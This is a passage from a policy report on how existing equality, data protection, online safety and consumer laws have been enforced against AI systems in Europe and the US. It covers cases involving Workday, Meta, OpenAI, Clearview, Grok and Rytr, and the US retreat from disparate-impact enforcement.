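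None of these rulings decides whether Workday's tools discriminate. On 10 November 2026 the company asked the judge to break up the age group and refuse the wider classes the plaintiffs want, which could include millions of people. It called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It said two different companies had built the three disputed features, and each customer chose which to switch on. It also argued there was no evidence its AI had scored the people in the age group. The hearing is on 9 March 2027 (Mills 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

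If the judge breaks up the group after that hearing, each person would have to sue alone, and few could afford to prove a statistical pattern across employers. If she keeps it together, one lawsuit could cover a tool that more than 11,500 organisations use.

Another American vendor, SafeRent Solutions, has already settled. It sold landlords a score for prospective tenants, and in 2022 tenants sued, alleging that the score disadvantaged Black and Hispanic people who used housing vouchers. In 2024 SafeRent agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to pay about $2.3 million and to stop scoring voucher holders in most cases for five years. Private and legal aid lawyers brought the case, but the Justice Department had filed a statement supporting the tenants' reading of the law.

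### Meta's job advertisements

The best-known European rulings concern how Facebook decides who sees job advertisements. An employer can ask Meta, Facebook's owner, to show a vacancy to any adult in a country. Meta's algorithm then selects the people it predicts are most likely to respond. If more men than women have clicked on similar advertisements, it will show the vacancy mostly to men, without anyone having requested this.

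Global Witness, a campaign group, bought job advertisements and checked who saw them. In its first British test, in 2021, 96% of the people who saw an advertisement for mechanics were men, and 95% of those who saw one for nursery nurses were women. If equal numbers of men and women could have seen the mechanics' advertisement, a man was about 24 times as likely to see it as a woman.

Two equality bodies ruled on complaints based on this research. On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had indirectly discriminated by sex. It said Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm to prevent this. In October 2025 the French Defender of Rights, an independent authority that handles discrimination complaints, reached the same conclusion. It recommended that Meta make its job advertising non-discriminatory and gave the company three months to report what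 it had done.

Neither decision was binding. Dutch courts have to take the Institute's opinions seriously, but the Institute cannot fine anyone or order a change. The Defender can publicise a refusal to comply. Meta said it disagreed with the French decision and already stopped advertisers from choosing the sex of the audience for job advertisements. That does not answer the complaint, which was about the algorithm's choices. Meta does not appear to have announced any change to how it distributes these advertisements in response to either decision. The French decision seems to be the latest of its kind.

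Meta did change its system when an American agency had the power to force it to. In June 2022, Meta settled a Justice Department lawsuit over housing advertisements by paying $115,054, the maximum penalty, and agreeing to build a new tool under court supervision. The tool compares the people who have seen an advertisement with everyone who was eligible to see it. If the two groups differ too much by sex or estimated ethnicity, the tool changes how much Meta bids to show the advertisement to particular people. Meta later extended the tool to American job advertisements. A technical remedy existed before the Dutch and French bodies ruled.

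Some European equality authorities can give binding orders. In 2018 Finland's equality tribunal banned a lender, Svea Ekonomi, from scoring applicants by sex, age, first language and place of residence, under threat of a €100,000 fine. A man refused credit by the company had complained to the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, who took the case to the tribunal. The man would have qualified if he had been a woman or a native speaker of Swedish. The scoring used simple statistics rather than machine learning in today's sense, but the authorities dealt with it under general equality law and with a small staff.

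### Where the cases came from

| Case | Who raised the problem | Who brought the case | Formal action by a public body? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber Eats (UK) | The courier | The courier, with EHRC and union money | No |
| South Wales Police (UK) | A man the cameras had scanned | The same man, with Liberty's support | No |
| Metropolitan Police (UK) | A man police had wrongly stopped, and campaigners | The same people, through crowdfunding | No; the EHRC intervened |
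| iTutorGroup (US) | A job applicant | EEOC | Yes |
| Workday (US) | A job applicant | Private lawyers | No; the EEOC filed a brief |
| SafeRent (US) | Tenants | Private and legal aid lawyers | No |
| Meta housing advertisements (US) | Journalists, then the housing department | Justice Department | Yes |
| Dutch exam software | A student | The student | No; non-binding ruling |
| Meta job advertisements (Netherlands, France) | Campaign groups | Campaign groups | No; non-binding rulings |
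| Svea Ekonomi (Finland) | A rejected borrower | Non-Discrimination Ombudsman | Yes |

Public bodies took formal action in three of the ten cases, and only the one against Meta's housing advertisements clearly involved a system that learned from data. It was also the case in which a regulator came closest to finding the problem itself. Journalists had shown in 2016 that advertisers could exclude people by ethnicity, but the housing department itself alleged in 2019 that Meta's algorithm skewed audiences even when advertisers did not want it to.

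British campaigners have done similar work. A director of Privacy International told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in October 2025 that in 2019 the group had uncovered an algorithm the Department for Work and Pensions was using to choose people for fraud investigations. Carlo told the same hearing that her group had found another of the department's algorithms wrongly flagging 200,000 people for benefit reviews. She said such information was "incredibly hard" to get. Groups like hers choose their targets partly by what they can find out and what supporters will fund, so police cameras and benefits have drawn more attention than recruitment software.

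Gaps in discrimination law alone do not easily explain the equality bodies' record. Courts and equality bodies have applied general equality statutes to face checks, credit scores and advertising algorithms, and American judges have let claims against vendors proceed. Lack of money explains more of the record, especially in Britain, but not all of it. Global Witness also sent its 2021 findings to the EHRC, which does not appear to have announced any investigation. In the Netherlands, anyone can ask the Institute for a free ruling, and it normally has to give one, whereas the EHRC chooses which complaints to pursue. If Parliament had given the EHRC a duty to answer complaints, and the staff to do so, it would have had to say whether Facebook's advertisements broke British law.

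## What data protection and online safety regulators did

Data protection authorities in the EU have much of what the EHRC lacks. Anyone can complain to one for free, the authority has to look into the complaint, and it can fine a company or order it to stop. Regulators in Europe now use data protection law against AI more than any other existing law, in cases that include chatbots, face-search engines and software that tracks warehouse staff. But companies appear not to have paid most of the money these authorities demanded.

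### Why data protection law reaches so far

Malcolm told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the ICO was a "whole-economy regulator" because the GDPR covers any handling of personal data. The ICO can deal with a chain of leisure centres one month and a language model developer the next.

The law also makes organisations do some of the regulator's work. An organisation needs a legal basis, such as consent, before it uses personal data. A developer that copies billions of web pages can't ask everyone who appears on them, so it usually relies on its "legitimate interests". It must then identify a genuine interest and show that it needs the data for that purpose and that people's rights do not outweigh the interest. A regulator can ask for a written assessment of these points, and a developer that never made one can face enforcement even if its model has harmed nobody.

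Data protection law often covers developers that equality law does not. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that SCHUFA, a German credit agency, was itself making an automated decision when it produced a score that lenders relied on heavily. A company that only supplies a score can therefore owe duties directly to the people it scores. Mobley is trying to establish something similar against Workday in the US.

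Besides imposing large fines, authorities can ban a company from using people's data, which for a chatbot means closing in that country.

Data protection law does not cover harms unrelated to personal data. If a chatbot tells a man to mix two cleaning products and the fumes injure him, the fault lies in the advice, not in how the company handled his data.

Even when a case involves personal data, data protection law can make fairness harder to achieve. It requires firms to collect no more personal data than they need, but Malcolm said that "the more you minimise the data, the more bias you create" in some systems. For example, an employer that holds no data on applicants' ethnicity will struggle to check whether its software treats ethnic groups differently.

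### ChatGPT in Italy

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first to act against a leading chatbot. On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop using Italians' data, and OpenAI closed the service in Italy. OpenAI reopened it about four weeks later with a fuller privacy notice, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and a question about the user's age.

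The fine took until December 2024, when the Garante announced a €15 million penalty and told OpenAI to run a public information campaign. The Garante found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without identifying an adequate legal basis, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). It also found that the company had not reported the March 2023 breach, which affected about 440 Italian users (Gupta, in *OpenAI's €15M ChatGPT fine, annulled in 2026*).

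A court in Rome suspended the Garante's decision against OpenAI in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. The judgment rested almost entirely on the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's EUR15M fine and it wasn't even close*. Under that rule, a company based in one EU country deals mainly with that country's authority. OpenAI had no EU base when the Garante opened its case, so any national authority could act. By the time the Garante imposed the fine, OpenAI had set up in Ireland, and the Irish Data Protection Commission had become its lead regulator. The court also cancelled the information campaign, according to *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026) by WSGR, OpenAI's lawyers.

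The one-stop-shop rule sensibly keeps 27 regulators from reaching different conclusions about the same product, but in this case it also let OpenAI change its regulator by opening an office during an investigation. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* called this a structural weakness in European enforcement and noted that the court had not found OpenAI innocent. The Irish authority can still examine the same questions, but it does not appear to have fined OpenAI. Any further appeal in Italy would go to the Court of Cassation.

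Italy's case against OpenAI quickly led to changes in the product but brought in no money, because a court overturned the fine. The ruling did not undo the changes, which OpenAI had made in 2023 to restore its service.

### Replika, DeepSeek and Clothoff

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, banned Replika, an app that offers users a virtual friend or partner, from using Italians' data, partly because it gave children unsuitable replies. In April 2025 it fined Luka, the American company behind the app, €5 million and found that the app's age checks were still inadequate. No court ruling on this fine or record of payment appears to be public. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) leaves out Replika when it sums up the record as "One Fine, Zero Survivors".

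The Garante has issued similar bans since. It acted against DeepSeek in January 2025, after the company told the regulator, in reply to its questions, that EU law did not apply to DeepSeek. In October 2025 it acted against Clothoff, an app that makes fake nude pictures. These orders can lead to an app's removal from Italian app stores, but they cannot affect copies of DeepSeek's open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

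### Clearview's unpaid fines

Clearview AI, an American company, has copied more than 30 billion photographs of faces from the internet. Its software turns each face into a string of numbers, and a police officer can upload a picture of a stranger to find other photographs of the same person. The people in the photographs have not agreed to this, and the GDPR requires extra protection for data that identifies someone by their face.

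Authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022. The French authority, the CNIL, added €5.2 million the next year because Clearview had not shown that it had obeyed an order to delete French people's data. The Dutch authority imposed another €30.5 million in 2024. These penalties total €95.7 million, and Clearview does not appear to have paid any of them.

Clearview says it has no customers or place of business in the EU and that the GDPR does not apply to it. It lost the right to appeal the Dutch decision because it did not contest it in time, but a European authority cannot easily seize money in New York. The Dutch authority said it was looking into whether it could hold the company's directors personally responsible. In October 2025 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers.

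Clearview did appeal in the UK, where the ICO fined it £7.5 million in May 2022 after proposing just over £17 million in 2021. A tribunal overturned the fine in October 2023. It accepted that Clearview's software could be used to monitor people in Britain, but held that the ICO had no jurisdiction because the customers were foreign police and security agencies. The Upper Tribunal disagreed in October 2025, holding that a private company does not escape the law merely because foreign governments buy its product, and sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide the rest of the appeal. There appears to have been no final ruling on the fine, more than four years after the ICO imposed it.

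Private claimants got further in the US, where Clearview has assets. In 2022 it settled a lawsuit under an Illinois law on biometric data by agreeing not to sell its database to most private companies. In 2025 a judge approved a separate settlement that gave the people in the photographs a 23% stake in the company. The European authorities had found breaches of a law at least as strict, so the difference seems to be that Clearview could not ignore an American court.

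### Snap's chatbot and Serco's face scans

Snap added a chatbot called My AI to its messaging app, Snapchat, in 2023. In October that year the ICO told Snap in a preliminary enforcement notice that the company might not have properly assessed the risks to the privacy of users, especially those aged 13 to 17. A final notice could have made Snap withdraw the chatbot in Britain. Snap carried out a new risk assessment, and in May 2024 the ICO closed the case without further action.

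The preliminary notice does not count as a formal action because such notices impose no duty. It still seems to have led Snap to revise its assessment, which the company might otherwise have left unchanged. It is harder to tell whether teenagers became any safer, since the chatbot remained available.

The ICO issued final notices to Serco Leisure and eight related organisations in February 2024. The organisations had used facial recognition and fingerprints to check when more than 2,000 staff at 38 leisure centres arrived and left work. The ICO found that staff had no clear way to opt out, and that Serco could have used cards or fobs. It gave the organisations three months to stop and to delete the data they did not have to keep. Serco said it would comply. The ICO imposed no fine and did not need to test whether the software recognised some faces better than others.

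The Serco case would have been difficult for the EHRC, which would have had to find a group that the software put at a disadvantage. Under data protection law, the regulator only had to show that the employer did not need the scans.

### Scanners and scores at work

In December 2023 the CNIL fined Amazon's French warehouse company €32 million, about 3% of its turnover. Workers' handheld scanners recorded each item they handled. The software flagged anyone who scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, which might mean careless work, and anyone whose scanner was idle for more than ten minutes. The CNIL thought staff might have to justify even short breaks, and objected to Amazon keeping everyone's figures for 31 days. France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, reportedly cut the fine to €15 million two years later. In December 2024 the CNIL fined a property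 company €40,000 for measuring office staff's inactivity and taking screenshots of their computers.

Neither French system needed to learn from data, so they were probably not AI by the British government's definition. But the CNIL's action on them is the closest any regulator has come to examining the kind of warehouse targets HSE could have looked at, and the CNIL could act before any worker had a back injury.

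Foodinho, the Italian arm of the delivery company Glovo, used an algorithm to score couriers and decide who could book the best shifts. In 2021 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined it €2.6 million, partly for not checking that the algorithm was accurate and fair. A Milan court annulled the fine, but the Court of Cassation reversed that ruling in 2023 and sent the case back. In November 2024 the Garante fined Foodinho another €5 million. It had opened that investigation after a courier died in a road accident and the app sent him an automatic message saying that it had deactivated his account.

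### Fines announced, upheld and paid

| Case | Announced | Result in court | Collected | Change in the product or practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Italy) | €15m | Annulled in 2026 | Nothing | New notice, objection form and age question after the 2023 ban |
| Replika (Italy) | €5m | No ruling known | Not known | Age checks, which the Garante found inadequate |
| Clearview (Italy, Greece, France, Netherlands) | €95.7m | No fine known to have fallen | Apparently nothing | None confirmed |
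| Clearview (UK) | £7.5m | Overturned in 2023, revived in 2025, still undecided | Apparently nothing | None confirmed |
| Snap (UK) | No fine | No case | Not applicable | New risk assessment |
| Serco Leisure (UK) | No fine | No ruling known | Not applicable | Order to stop face and fingerprint scans |
| Amazon warehouses (France) | €32m | Reportedly cut to €15m | Not known | None confirmed |
| Foodinho (Italy) | €7.6m in two fines | First fine annulled, then sent back for a new ruling | Not known | Orders to change how the app treats couriers |

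The euro fines add up to €155.3 million. The fines against Clearview and OpenAI make up €110.7 million of that, or 71%, and the authorities have apparently collected none of it. If Amazon's fine was cut as reported, they could have collected at most €27.6 million, or 18% of the total they announced.

### Changes without an order

Regulators have also changed AI products without issuing a fine or an order. The ICO says in *We're influencing change to AI products and services* (2026) that its engagement led to changes at Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta, and got companies to stop some uses of data until they could meet their legal obligations. By October, ten AI developers had changed their practices or, in some cases, only promised to, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course*. Richard Nevinson of the ICO then turned to AI agents, telling companies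 that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan).

Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many of the largest technology companies for the whole EU, works in much the same way. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes five years of advice to AI companies on matters such as legal basis, children and the right to object. The regulator has occasionally gone beyond advice. In August 2024 it asked Ireland's High Court to stop X, Elon Musk's social network, from training its chatbot Grok on European users' posts. X agreed within days to suspend the training, and a month later made a binding promise not to use the posts it had collected that summer.

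A similar problem arose in November 2026. X had trained models on information that its AI agent, Grok Bot, had gathered about other people. X suspended the practice at the Irish regulator's request, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*. A credible threat of court action may make such requests more effective, but X had still launched the agent without first solving the problem.

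### Grok's sexualised images

The most serious test of existing law came from the same chatbot, Grok, which is built by Musk's company xAI and replies to users publicly on X. In late December 2025 people began asking it to edit photographs of real women and children to show them in bikinis or sexual poses. AI Forensics, a research group, studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January. More than half of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those people appeared to be women, Computer Weekly reported. At least 23,000 images amounted to child sexual abuse material, according to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, who drew on an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

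Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later. Three days after that, X said it had taken measures to stop the Grok account from making intimate images of people. Ofcom welcomed this but kept the investigation open (Ofcom, 2026). According to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*, X also blocked such requests in countries where the images are illegal and restricted image tools on the Grok account to paying subscribers.

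The Online Safety Act gave Ofcom a clear case against X and a very weak one against xAI. X has duties over an illegal image that Grok posts in a public reply. But xAI's standalone Grok app can make the same image for one person in private, and Ofcom (2026) concluded that it could not investigate this. Such images fall into the chatbot gap that Narayan asked Parliament to close. Ofcom could only consider whether the app needed age checks because the app could produce pornography.

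The ICO did not have this difficulty, because if a man asks the standalone app to undress a photograph of a colleague, xAI has processed her personal data whether or not he shows the result to anyone. The ICO contacted both companies on 7 January, according to RPC's *ICO opens formal investigations into X’s data processing regarding Grok AI* (2026), and opened formal investigations into both on 3 February (ICO, 2026). The law firm Macfarlanes, in *X marks the spot*, thought data protection law was arguably the more straightforward legal route.

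The European Commission used the Digital Services Act, a 2022 law that requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. On 8 January it ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok, and on 26 January it opened formal proceedings. The Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists two main questions: whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks, and whether it should have sent the Commission a special risk report before adding Grok's features.

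X's annual risk reports look like strong evidence on the first question. Vergnolle found that none of the three X had filed mentioned Grok as a risk. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". X could argue that Grok was a separate service, but Vergnolle concluded from the legal and technical links between the companies that Grok was part of X or a related system, so X should have assessed it.

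In February the Irish Data Protection Commission (2026) opened its own inquiry into X. Canada's privacy commissioner was already investigating X and in January extended his investigation to the deepfakes. The table shows how far each inquiry had progressed by 5 December.

| Regulator | Law | Opened | Days so far | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | Online Safety Act | 12 January | 327 | Narrowed in October; no provisional finding |
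| European Commission | Digital Services Act | 26 January | 313 | No provisional finding |
| ICO, now Information Commission | UK GDPR | 3 February | 305 | None announced |
| Data Protection Commission (Ireland) | GDPR | 16 February | 292 | None announced |
| Privacy Commissioner (Canada) | Federal privacy law | Extended 15 January | 147, then finished | Breach found on 11 June |

The Canadian privacy commissioner finished his inquiry first, and The Canadian Press reported his finding in *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (2026). But he cannot fine companies, so he had less to lose from a successful appeal than regulators who can. Governments that skipped such inquiries moved faster. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok within two weeks of the first reports, and French prosecutors, treating the matter as a possible crime, searched X's Paris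 offices on 3 February.

Ofcom obtained one improvement during its investigation of X, but it had little to do with Grok. Ofcom found that some accounts could see pornography without proving their age, and X fixed this at once. The gap was not directly related to the reports that had prompted the case, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom then stopped pursuing X's duties to children, without making any finding on them, so that it could concentrate on illegal content.

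Grok's safeguards remained incomplete. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit images still on the platform. An EU ban on apps that make such images took effect in December, before any of the European inquiries had reached a provisional finding.

### Why the Grok cases are slow

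Ofcom has completed other cases. In September 2026 it fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and another £30,000 for ignoring a request for information (Ofcom, 2026). An inspector can tell whether a site has an age check by visiting it, but to prove that X did too little about Grok, Ofcom has to establish what X knew, which safeguards it could reasonably have used, and how quickly it removed images.

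The Commission's Grok investigation could take years, judging by its other cases. It opened an investigation into Meta in April 2024 and announced provisional findings about scam advertisements only on 3 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). At that pace, it would reach provisional findings on Grok in about August 2028. It could then fine X up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

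X would probably contest the result. The Commission fined it €120 million in December 2025, in a case that was not about AI. The Commission accepted X's proposed corrective measures in July 2026 (Lecourrier.vn (2026), *L’UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l’amende prononcée fin 2025*), but X is also asking the EU's General Court to annul the fine. The US Justice Department has applied to support X (Cook and Chan (2026), *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

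Regulators have good reason to be careful. Ofcom said a fair process was essential if its final decisions were to "stick", and the Garante's experience with OpenAI shows what can happen when a court finds a flaw. But companies decide how their products work while regulators work through that process, and most of the changes to Grok came in the first weeks, when publicity was greatest.

### Bans did more than fines

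Data protection authorities had several advantages over the regulators in earlier sections. They could act against the developer as well as the deployer, in any industry, without proving that anyone had suffered a particular kind of harm. They could also order a company to stop before finishing an investigation. The EHRC would need to go to court for that, and NHTSA could not make Tesla switch off its software during its investigation.

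Bans were the most useful of these powers, and they worked best on companies with something to lose in the country. OpenAI changed ChatGPT within a month to get its Italian users back. Serco also had a business to protect, because it ran leisure centres in the UK. Clearview was not seeking business in Europe, and larger fines did not make it comply.

The Garante is also a test of the argument about resources. It has roughly 200 staff, compared with about 1,000 at the ICO, yet it acted against OpenAI, Replika, DeepSeek, Clothoff, Clearview and Foodinho. Larger regulators evidently did not fail to bring such cases for lack of money, and more money would not have saved the OpenAI fine.

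Courts have not rejected the idea that data protection law applies to AI. The Rome court ruled on which authority was in charge, and the Upper Tribunal in London confirmed that British law could apply to Clearview. But few of the larger penalties have yet been upheld in full on appeal, and no court has made a final ruling on whether training a chatbot like ChatGPT on scraped personal data broke the GDPR in the way the Garante said.

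## What happened to enforcement when governments changed

A new government can change how a regulator treats every case, whereas a court overturns one fine at a time. After January 2025, the new US administration made such a change at most of the agencies that had promised to apply existing law to AI.

Nine departments and agencies signed the April 2024 version of the joint statement. According to JD Supra, which publishes articles by law firms and consultants, the signers listed the laws they enforced and their guidance on automated systems. The EEOC listed two documents, one on how disability law applies to hiring software and one on how to check such software for disparate impact. It took both off its website in late January 2025, within days of President Trump's return to office. The joint statements had no legal force, so nobody had to repeal them.

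The EEOC, the CFPB, the FTC and the departments of justice and education have all since cut back or ended their work on disparate impact, and the housing department has proposed to do the same.

### Closing the complaints

The main instruction came in an executive order of 23 April 2025, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*. Trump told all agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of any law to the extent that it includes disparate-impact liability. He gave them 45 days to review pending cases and 90 days to review earlier court settlements. The order does not mention AI, but it matters a great deal for AI because a program that ranks job applicants has no motive, so complaints about such programs usually rest on their effects rather than intent.

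In a memo of 15 September 2025, the EEOC told its staff to close almost all charges based solely on disparate impact by the end of that month. Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers' Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025) reported that workers would get letters allowing them to sue within 90 days. They keep their legal claim but lose a free investigation in which the EEOC could have demanded the employer's records. A rejected applicant who suspects a CV-ranking program now has to find a lawyer in that time, and the lawyer must usually persuade a judge that the claim is plausible before the employer has to hand over any data.

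Leah Cross, a former Amazon delivery driver, sued to make the EEOC reopen her charge that Amazon denied drivers bathroom breaks, which she said put women at a disadvantage (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Cross v. U.S. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission*). In November 2025 a federal judge dismissed the lawsuit. He held that the EEOC closing her file was not an injury she could sue over, and that a ruling in her favour would not remedy it (Bloomberg Law). If other judges agree, workers cannot make the EEOC enforce a part of the law that it has chosen not to enforce.

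In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the EEOC's guidelines were unconstitutional. In its view, Title VII forbids only practices that show a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. A hiring program trained on past hires would probably pass, because it predicts something the employer cares about and nobody meant it to exclude anyone. In October the EEOC sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on hiring tests (Law360).

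Judges do not have to follow the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion, and private lawsuits such as the one against Workday continue. *The Death of Disparate Impact*, by lawyers at Epstein Becker Green, calls the opinion "not an obituary". It also reports a warning from Kalpana Kotagal, the EEOC's only Democratic commissioner, that employers increasingly use AI tools that can contain inherent biases.

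The total number of EEOC lawsuits is a poor measure of these changes, because most of the fall came before the change of government. The EEOC reported 143 new lawsuits in the 2023 fiscal year and 111 in 2024, and Littler counted about 97 on a slightly narrower basis in 2026. After the change of government, the EEOC changed which kinds of case it would consider and dropped the kind best suited to AI.

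### The same statutes, enforced differently

Congress did not amend the main provisions that the agencies had cited. American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* noted that neither an agency nor the president can repeal a statute. The table shows what did change.

| Statute | What it still contains | What agencies changed | Who can still use it |
|---|---|---|---|
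| Title VII (jobs) | An explicit ban on unjustified disparate impact | EEOC closed charges and plans to withdraw its guidelines | Workers; the EEOC, for intentional discrimination |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | A ban on discrimination; a duty to give reasons for refusing credit | CFPB withdrew its two circulars on algorithms and removed the "effects test" from its rules | Borrowers and states; federal agencies, for intentional discrimination |
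| Fair Housing Act | A ban on discrimination, which the Supreme Court read in 2015 to include disparate impact | Housing department proposed removing its disparate-impact rules | Tenants, buyers and states |
| FTC Act, section 5 | A ban on unfair or deceptive practices | FTC set aside the Rytr order and gave up discrimination claims | Only the FTC, though states have similar laws |

The CFPB is the closest test of whether staffing or priorities matter more. The administration tried to dismiss nearly two-thirds of its workforce. An appeals court blocked this in June 2026 (Berry 2026, *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*), and in July a judge approved an agreement to pause mass layoffs until the Senate confirms a permanent director (Berry). But the CFPB had already changed course in May 2025, when it withdrew 67 guidance documents, including its two circulars on credit algorithms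 (America's Credit Unions, *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*). It said the withdrawals were not necessarily final.

This test is imperfect because staffing did not stay constant. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a report on 1 December 2026 about significant changes to the bureau's priorities and workforce (GAO). Congress had also voted in 2025 to cut the maximum the bureau could draw from the Federal Reserve by almost half. The bureau had no existing flow of public cases over AI credit refusals to interrupt, but lenders no longer faced the prospect of one and lost some clear advice.

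### The Rytr case

Rytr sells an AI writing assistant with more than 40 templates for emails, song lyrics, job descriptions and other documents. One template, "Testimonial & Review", turned a product name or a few keywords into a finished review. Someone who entered little more than "dog shampoo" might receive a paragraph about a shinier coat and less shedding. Users who paid $29 a month could generate unlimited reviews.

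On 25 September 2024 the FTC, then under Khan, accused Rytr of breaking section 5 in two ways. First, it had given its customers the means to deceive people by generating reviews with specific details that the customer had not supplied and that would almost certainly be false. Second, the service was unfair because it was likely to pollute the market with fake reviews. According to the company's records, some users had generated hundreds or even thousands of them. Consumer Reports (2024), a consumer group, supported the case and argued that fake reviews persist partly because the platforms that make them easy face few consequences. Rytr settled, and the final order in December 2024 banned it from offering any AI service that generates reviews or testimonials.

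Two of the five commissioners voted against the case. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, pointed out that the complaint did not identify any published Rytr review. He accepted that a company can be liable for supplying a tool, but only in limited situations. One is when the tool has no real use except deception, like the punch boards that shops once used for illegal lotteries. Another is when the supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will deceive people, as in a 1963 case where a clockmaker was liable because it let another firm use its name while knowing that the firm was misleading buyers. Rytr's template had honest uses, since a customer with a real opinion might want help with a first draft. Ferguson wrote that, on the majority's reasoning, the makers of pencils and word processors would break the law too.

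Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, argued that the FTC should not use settlements to obtain orders that a court would be very unlikely to grant.

Trump made Ferguson the FTC's chair in January 2025 and dismissed the two remaining Democratic commissioners that March. In its AI Action Plan, published in July, the White House told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change any that "unduly burden AI innovation". On 22 December the FTC voted 2–0 to set aside the Rytr order, its first action under the plan, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the commissioners adopted the arguments of the two dissents and added that an order not based on a violation could not benefit consumers. Rytr consented, so no party defended the original order.

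Ferguson was right that the complaint had a gap, but his comparison with pencils is weak because a pencil maker does not hold records of what its customers write. Rytr's records showed users producing more reviews than any honest shopper would need. The FTC could have investigated whether those users posted the reviews and whether Rytr had reason to suspect it. Evidence of both would have met Ferguson's own test. Because Rytr settled and the FTC then reversed its position, no court decided what section 5 requires of a developer whose product makes deception easy.

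At about the same time, the FTC sent companies letters about its 2024 rule against fake reviews. Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) described this as a shift in focus from the technology to the conduct. Under this approach, a shop that posts invented reviews can still be punished, but the company that mass-produces them usually won't be.

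### Which FTC cases continued

The FTC promised to keep pursuing companies that use AI to break the law or mislead people about what their AI can do (FTC). It has kept bringing cases over misleading claims. It announced 17 main AI cases from August 2023 to May 2026, with 11 in the 18 months up to the change of leadership and six in the 16 months after it. The earlier group included two AI-harm cases, against Rite Aid and Rytr. The later group has none, unless the borderline case against Cleo AI counts. Two cases are too few to establish a trend, and the current investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic could still lead to a third.

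The new leadership also reopened older settlements unrelated to AI. In August 2026 it loosened some obligations in three discrimination cases against car dealers, according to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement*.

### The case against disparate-impact liability

Ferguson and his fellow commissioner, Mark Meador, explained their reasons in the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims*. Their main objection was that almost any policy affects groups differently, so a firm can reliably protect itself only by making its results proportional across groups. They argued that this means treating people according to their race, which civil rights law exists to prevent. They also complained that officials often do not know borrowers' race and guess it from surnames and addresses,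 and they thought a firm should not carry the stigma of racism without evidence that it meant to discriminate.

The worry about quotas is reasonable. The retailer whose software picked 25% of male applicants and 15% of female ones could raise the women's rate to four-fifths of the men's by interviewing 20 more women, whatever their scores, or by stopping the software from marking down career breaks. US law already discourages the first response. In 1991 Congress banned employers from adjusting test scores by race or sex, and in 2009 the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out a promotion test because of the racial pattern in its results.

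The commissioners answered that intentional discrimination remains illegal and that judges are good at seeing through excuses. Their answer works when a manager is hiding a motive. But if a model has learned from past hires to mark down graduates of certain colleges, the employer may not know it and may have no motive to uncover. An intent test therefore excludes much of the harm that officials had in mind when they promised there would be no AI exemption.

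The FTC's narrower legal argument is stronger. Section 5 does not mention discrimination, name any protected group or explain when a difference is justified. Chopra had urged the FTC in 2020 to use it against discriminatory algorithms across the economy. Ferguson thought it implausible that Congress had passed the broadest discrimination law in American history in 1938 and no one had noticed until 2022. The FTC could give up the theory that Section 5 prohibits discrimination and still bring another case like Rite Aid, where it could point to a substantial injury to shoppers.

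The same flexible wording can also support the opposite policy. Free Press, an advocacy group, described the FTC's draft statement on AI and deception as an effort to police attempts to reduce bias in AI (*The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice*). Within three years, officials had proposed using the same unamended sentence of law against biased models and some of the methods for correcting them.

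### What the states did

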